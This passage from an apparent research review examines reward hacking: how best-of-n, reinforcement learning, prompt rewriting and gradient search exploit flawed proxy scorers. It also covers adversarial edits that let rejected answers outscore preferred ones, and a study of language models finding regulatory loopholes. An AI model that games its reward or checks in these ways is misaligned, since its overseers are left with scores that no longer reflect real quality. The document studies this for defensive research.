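| Guided sampling | 0.258 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| Gradient search on the empty prompt | 0.315 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

The empty-prompt search reached the highest proxy reward and also did best on the scores it hadn't optimized. The noise search reached a lower proxy reward, yet its aesthetic score fell below the original generator's. The other two scorers are also learned models and may share PickScore's flaws, but in a blind study with 16 people, the empty-prompt search also came first most often (42% of the time). People ranked the noise search slightly above guided sampling, which the other scores didn't predict.

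### One KL measure for weights, selection and prompts

Wahi makes the most direct attempt at a common measure, the whole-response KL averaged over the task's inputs. Developers can apply it whether they changed the weights, selected among samples or rewrote the prompt. Limiting a prompt's length doesn't limit this KL, because even a one-line instruction can change behavior a lot. The framework treats prompts as inputs to the policy, so it doesn't cover a search that directly edits the answer given to the scorer.

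Wahi links distance to exploitation by assuming a curve that gives the largest possible gap between average proxy and gold reward at each KL divergence. A developer who knows this curve and the farthest a method can move the policy can find an upper bound on that method's gap. But a method with a higher bound doesn't necessarily have a larger gap.

A counterexample with three outputs shows this. The initial policy gives each output a third of the time, and all three have a gold reward of 0. The proxy gives the second output 1 and the others 0, so the initial gap is 1/3. Each of two methods can either leave the policy alone or make one change:

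| | New probabilities | KL in nats | Gap after the change | Largest gap available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 | 1/3 |
| Method B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Method A can move the policy about 20 times as far in KL, but it moves probability away from the output that the proxy overrates, so its gap is largest at the start.

The example is correct but a bit artificial, because Method A's change lowers proxy reward and nobody optimizing the proxy would make it. The example shows that the distance a method could cover doesn't rank methods by risk. Distance might still rank by risk the policies that searching for high proxy reward actually produces.

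Wahi does prove one ranking that holds for any scorer. If method B can produce every policy that method A can, B's largest possible gap is at least as large as A's. This is close to a tautology. It also concerns only what a method could produce, so a search over the larger set may still miss an exploit that a narrower search finds quickly.

KL values also can't simply be added when developers combine methods. The best-of-n formula bounds the KL from the policy that produced the samples, so after a prompt change it no longer bounds the KL from the original policy. In the running example, suppose a new prompt raises the exploit from 0.1% to 5% of answers and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The prompt change moves the policy 0.15 nats from the original, and best-of-64 moves it at most 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from. Together they produce the exploit 96% of the time,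 which puts the final policy 6.5 nats from the original.

### Five outputs and two flawed scorers

A second example compares methods that do optimize the proxy. Wahi calculates every result exactly from the small table below and reports no new experiments with language models.

| Output | Initial probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
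| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Best-of-n can be applied directly, but exponential reweighting stands in for training the weights, and a restricted version of it stands in for changing the prompt. The restricted version can shift probability only along one fixed direction and only by a limited amount.

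With proxy A, best-of-n raises average gold reward from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68, but the reward then falls toward 0.10 as best-of-n selects output e more often. Exponential reweighting peaks at 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at the strongest setting in the paper. The restricted method ends at 0.60 because it reaches its limit before it can concentrate on e.

Those endpoints come from searches of different strengths, but the same formulas also allow a comparison at equal KL:

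| Method, with proxy A | KL in nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-9 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Exponential reweighting | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Restricted reweighting | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

All three methods match on KL and proxy reward, but the restricted method gains about a fifth less gold reward than best-of-9. Its fixed direction leads it to produce output e 11% of the time, compared with 4% for best-of-9. So KL and proxy reward together don't determine gold reward when the methods can reach different policies.

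Best-of-n and exponential reweighting also stay close at higher KL, with both reaching a gold reward of about 0.40 at about 2.7 nats. Both methods change an output's probability only according to its score, and KL works quite well as a common unit for such methods in this example.

Comparing proxies A and B shows how much the location of the flaw matters. Best-of-9 with proxy B lowers gold reward from 0.31 to 0.002 at a KL of only 0.68 nats, while best-of-5 with proxy A raises it to 0.65 at 0.74 nats. A KL limit tuned on one scorer could therefore be useless for another. The restricted method isn't safe with proxy B either, ending with a gold reward of 0.04, because the exploit was already common and producing it more often takes little movement.

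### Does robustness to edited inputs carry over to training?

A less ambitious goal is to predict which of two scorers a policy will exploit less, rather than how much exploitation a given amount of search will cause. There is some evidence that input attacks can help make this prediction.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models to resist edited inputs and then used them in reinforcement learning. Each attack takes an answer that people rejected and edits it until it outscores the preferred answer. It runs for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidate edits at each step and keeping the best 16. They attacked three rejected answers for each of 100 prompts.

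Their strongest defense penalized the reward model when adding typos, swapping tokens or inserting unrelated sentences raised an answer's score. It also trained the model to rank answers correctly after small shifts in the numbers that represent each token. The table gives results for reward models with 3 billion parameters and medium-strength training. Failed attacks count as 512 steps in the averages.

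| Attack | Success, ordinary reward model | Steps | Success, combined training | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and word shuffling | 93% | 98 | 63% | 276 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95% | 94 | 65% | 272 |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99% | 49 | 97% | 83 |

These figures also show that step counts can be misleading. Against the ordinary reward model, swaps suggested by a language model needed about half as many steps as gradient-guided ones, although they used no gradients from the reward model. The researchers add that reward models can look more robust than they are when attacks get fewer steps.

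The reinforcement learning runs trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against ordinary reward models and against ones with medium or strong combined training. The runs used two KL penalties, and all reward models' scores were put on a comparable scale. KL per token tended to be highest with the ordinary reward models, lower with the medium versions and lowest with the strong ones.

An AI judge then compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. With the lower KL penalty, policies trained on the medium version won 46.3% of comparisons against policies trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 42.6%. With the higher penalty, they won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. The differences are small but statistically significant. Policies trained on more robust reward models moved less per token and gave slightly better answers.

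Robustness is a more convincing explanation for this than better accuracy on unedited answers. Medium-strength training also improved that accuracy, so accuracy could explain the medium version's results. But the strong version predicted ordinary preferences worse than the ordinary reward model did, and its policies still won by 46.5% to 42.5% at the lower penalty.

However, policies trained on the medium and strong versions did not differ significantly, so extra resistance to attacks didn't keep producing better policies. Tamber and colleagues also didn't track an independent gold reward during training, so their results can't show whether robustness changed the KL at which gold reward peaks. KL per token also leaves out response length.

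Even among input attacks, robustness to one doesn't reliably transfer to another, so a single robustness score would hide the differences. In tests on rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, training against inserted text cut the success rate of sentence insertion from 21% to 0.2%. But it also made gradient-guided swaps slightly easier, reducing the average number of steps they needed from 62 to 52.

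*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from language models. It found that tests which change a model's weights help predict the model's worst-case results under attacks on its inputs.

### The best scorer depends on the search

A reward model that is ideal for best-of-n can be a poor one for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order. Best-of-n uses only this order, so no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one. Policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

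Suppose the initial policy gives good and poor answers equally often and gives nonsense once in 1,000 tries. One reward model scores good answers 1, poor ones 0.99 and nonsense −1. Another scores them 1, 0 and −1. Both use the same range, and both rank everything correctly, so best-of-n makes the same choices with either. But the policy gradient shifts probability from poor to good answers in proportion to the difference in their scores, which is 100 times smaller with the first reward model.

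Reward variance is the variance of scores among the current policy's answers to the same prompt. It is low when the policy's usual answers have similar scores. Razin and colleagues prove that, with other factors fixed, the time needed to raise average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for both gold and proxy reward.

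For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer much higher than everything else. Training then takes at most about 1/p units of time, where p is that answer's initial probability. An exploit with an unusually high score could spread in the same way, so its initial probability matters for how quickly training amplifies it.

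In the main experiment, a model with 2.8 billion parameters learned from five ordinary reward models, a perfectly accurate one built to have low variance, and the gold reward. The ordinary reward models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of answers written by the policy. With all scores on the same scale, their variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the perfectly accurate model and 0.26 for the gold reward.

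The perfectly accurate model raised gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), even training directly on the gold reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the proxies. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, compared with −0.40 for accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models, including the one built to be slow, so the exact values don't mean much.

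Low variance slows training without necessarily making the result worse. In the experiments, gold reward leveled off sooner with an inaccurate proxy and could then fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically had a lower KL from the initial policy at a given gold reward. The perfectly accurate model therefore did poorly per gradient step, but accurate models generally did well per nat of KL. This is strong evidence against using steps to predict exploitation and much weaker evidence against using KL.

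Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly identical scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, which one produced the highest gold reward depended on the language model. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model favors, including its errors. One inaccurate reward model had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but gold reward didn't rise to match.

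### Has anyone run all three searches on one scorer?

No published experiment seems to have compared exploitation at equal KL across gradient search on inputs, best-of-n and reinforcement learning, all run against the same scorer. Several studies cover parts of this comparison.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, such as the conditions attached to airline tickets. A language model proposes strategies, and a simulator scores the outcomes. Some rules are old versions of real ones whose loopholes regulators later closed. Others are synthetic rules with planted loopholes, or fictional retellings of those. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes each method found when every method generated the same number of strategies.

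| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with feedback | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning came first on the historical rules but third on the fictional ones, where best-of-n came first. So even with an equal number of samples, the methods don't have a fixed ranking.

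The comparison is limited because best-of-n drew all its samples at once, while reinforcement learning and repeated prompting learned along the way which loopholes the simulation had already closed. The prompt searches changed the policy's instructions but did not edit the text that the simulator scored. The percentages measure how many different loopholes a method found, so a policy that severely exploited one loophole in every answer would score low. In one environment, reinforcement learning reached a score 25 times higher than repeated prompting did, but Wahi rightly warns against treating this as a general multiplier.

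Liu and colleagues also added a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the policy near its starting point. The penalty only marginally changed the share of loopholes found on the three sets of rules they tested. A policy can discover a loophole without moving far, as the low minimum KL for rare exploits would suggest.

Image research has more direct searches. Kim and colleagues compared gradient search, sampling and fine-tuning against the same scorers, but not at equal KL, and their sampling method wasn't best-of-n. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives gradient search 10 steps and best-of-n 10 samples and calls this a fair comparison. It is fair only in the number of attempts, because selecting the best of 10 samples has a KL of at most 1.4 nats, while 10 gradient steps have no fixed KL.

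Researchers who design molecules and materials have faced the same problem for longer. In *Design-Bench* (2022), gradient ascent on a design and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, both optimize learned models of how good a design is. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* reexamines an earlier result in which three search methods seemed to exploit their scorer. One method edited molecules through simulated evolution, and another trained a neural network to write them. The optimized score rose well above a control score that the searches didn't use, but the two scores had already disagreed on the original molecules. When the researchers chose data on which the scores initially agreed, none of the three methods produced a major gap, so much of the original gap seems to have existed before the search.

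### Is one distance enough?

Using one distance is best supported when we already know the scorer's errors, because with Wahi's curve a KL limit puts a ceiling on the gap for every method. Theory also supports treating different methods alike. Khalaf and colleagues cite proofs that best-of-n selection converges to KL-constrained reinforcement learning, and in the five-output example, two methods stay close at equal KL. Gao and colleagues found that, within one method, KL predicted gold reward well even when the policy was five times larger.

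But the required curve is very hard to obtain, because it has to cover the worst policy at each distance, including policies that nobody has trained. A curve measured with best-of-n describes typical best-of-n policies and may not apply to reinforcement learning, which can add many nats of divergence through changes that don't affect the score. A developer who knew the error on every possible output would have little need for a distance, because averaging the errors over the new policy's outputs would give the gap directly.

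The alternative to a single measure is to use at least three facts: how far the policy has moved, how likely the exploit was at the start, and which search method is used. For example, if an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million (a surprisal of 13.8 nats), best-of-n needs about 693,000 draws per prompt to return it half the time, at a KL of up to 12.4 nats. A trained policy could produce it equally often at a KL of 6.2 nats, but training has to sample it first. A gradient search on the input doesn't need a policy to sample anything first. One such search built a sequence with a surprisal of 1,340 nats in 1,000 iterations.

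Starting probability is therefore a good predictor of exploitation under best-of-n, a partial one under reinforcement learning and a very weak one under gradient search. KL measures how much a policy has changed, but we can't use it to predict whether a search will find a particular exploit. This makes the three-part account more convincing than a single distance, although nobody seems to have tested whether those three facts can predict exploitation by a method that wasn't used to fit the prediction.

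A single measure is probably not enough to predict exploitation in reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when a training run will begin to exploit its reward, and finds that how often the policy does so before training doesn't determine the timing. The timing is sensitive to several parts of the training recipe, which includes the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of sampled answers. *SimHack* therefore uses earlier training runs to learn how exploitation develops, and predicts a range of possible starting times for the new run. Repeated runs with identical settings can begin exploiting the reward at different times, because each samples different answers and reinforces what it finds.
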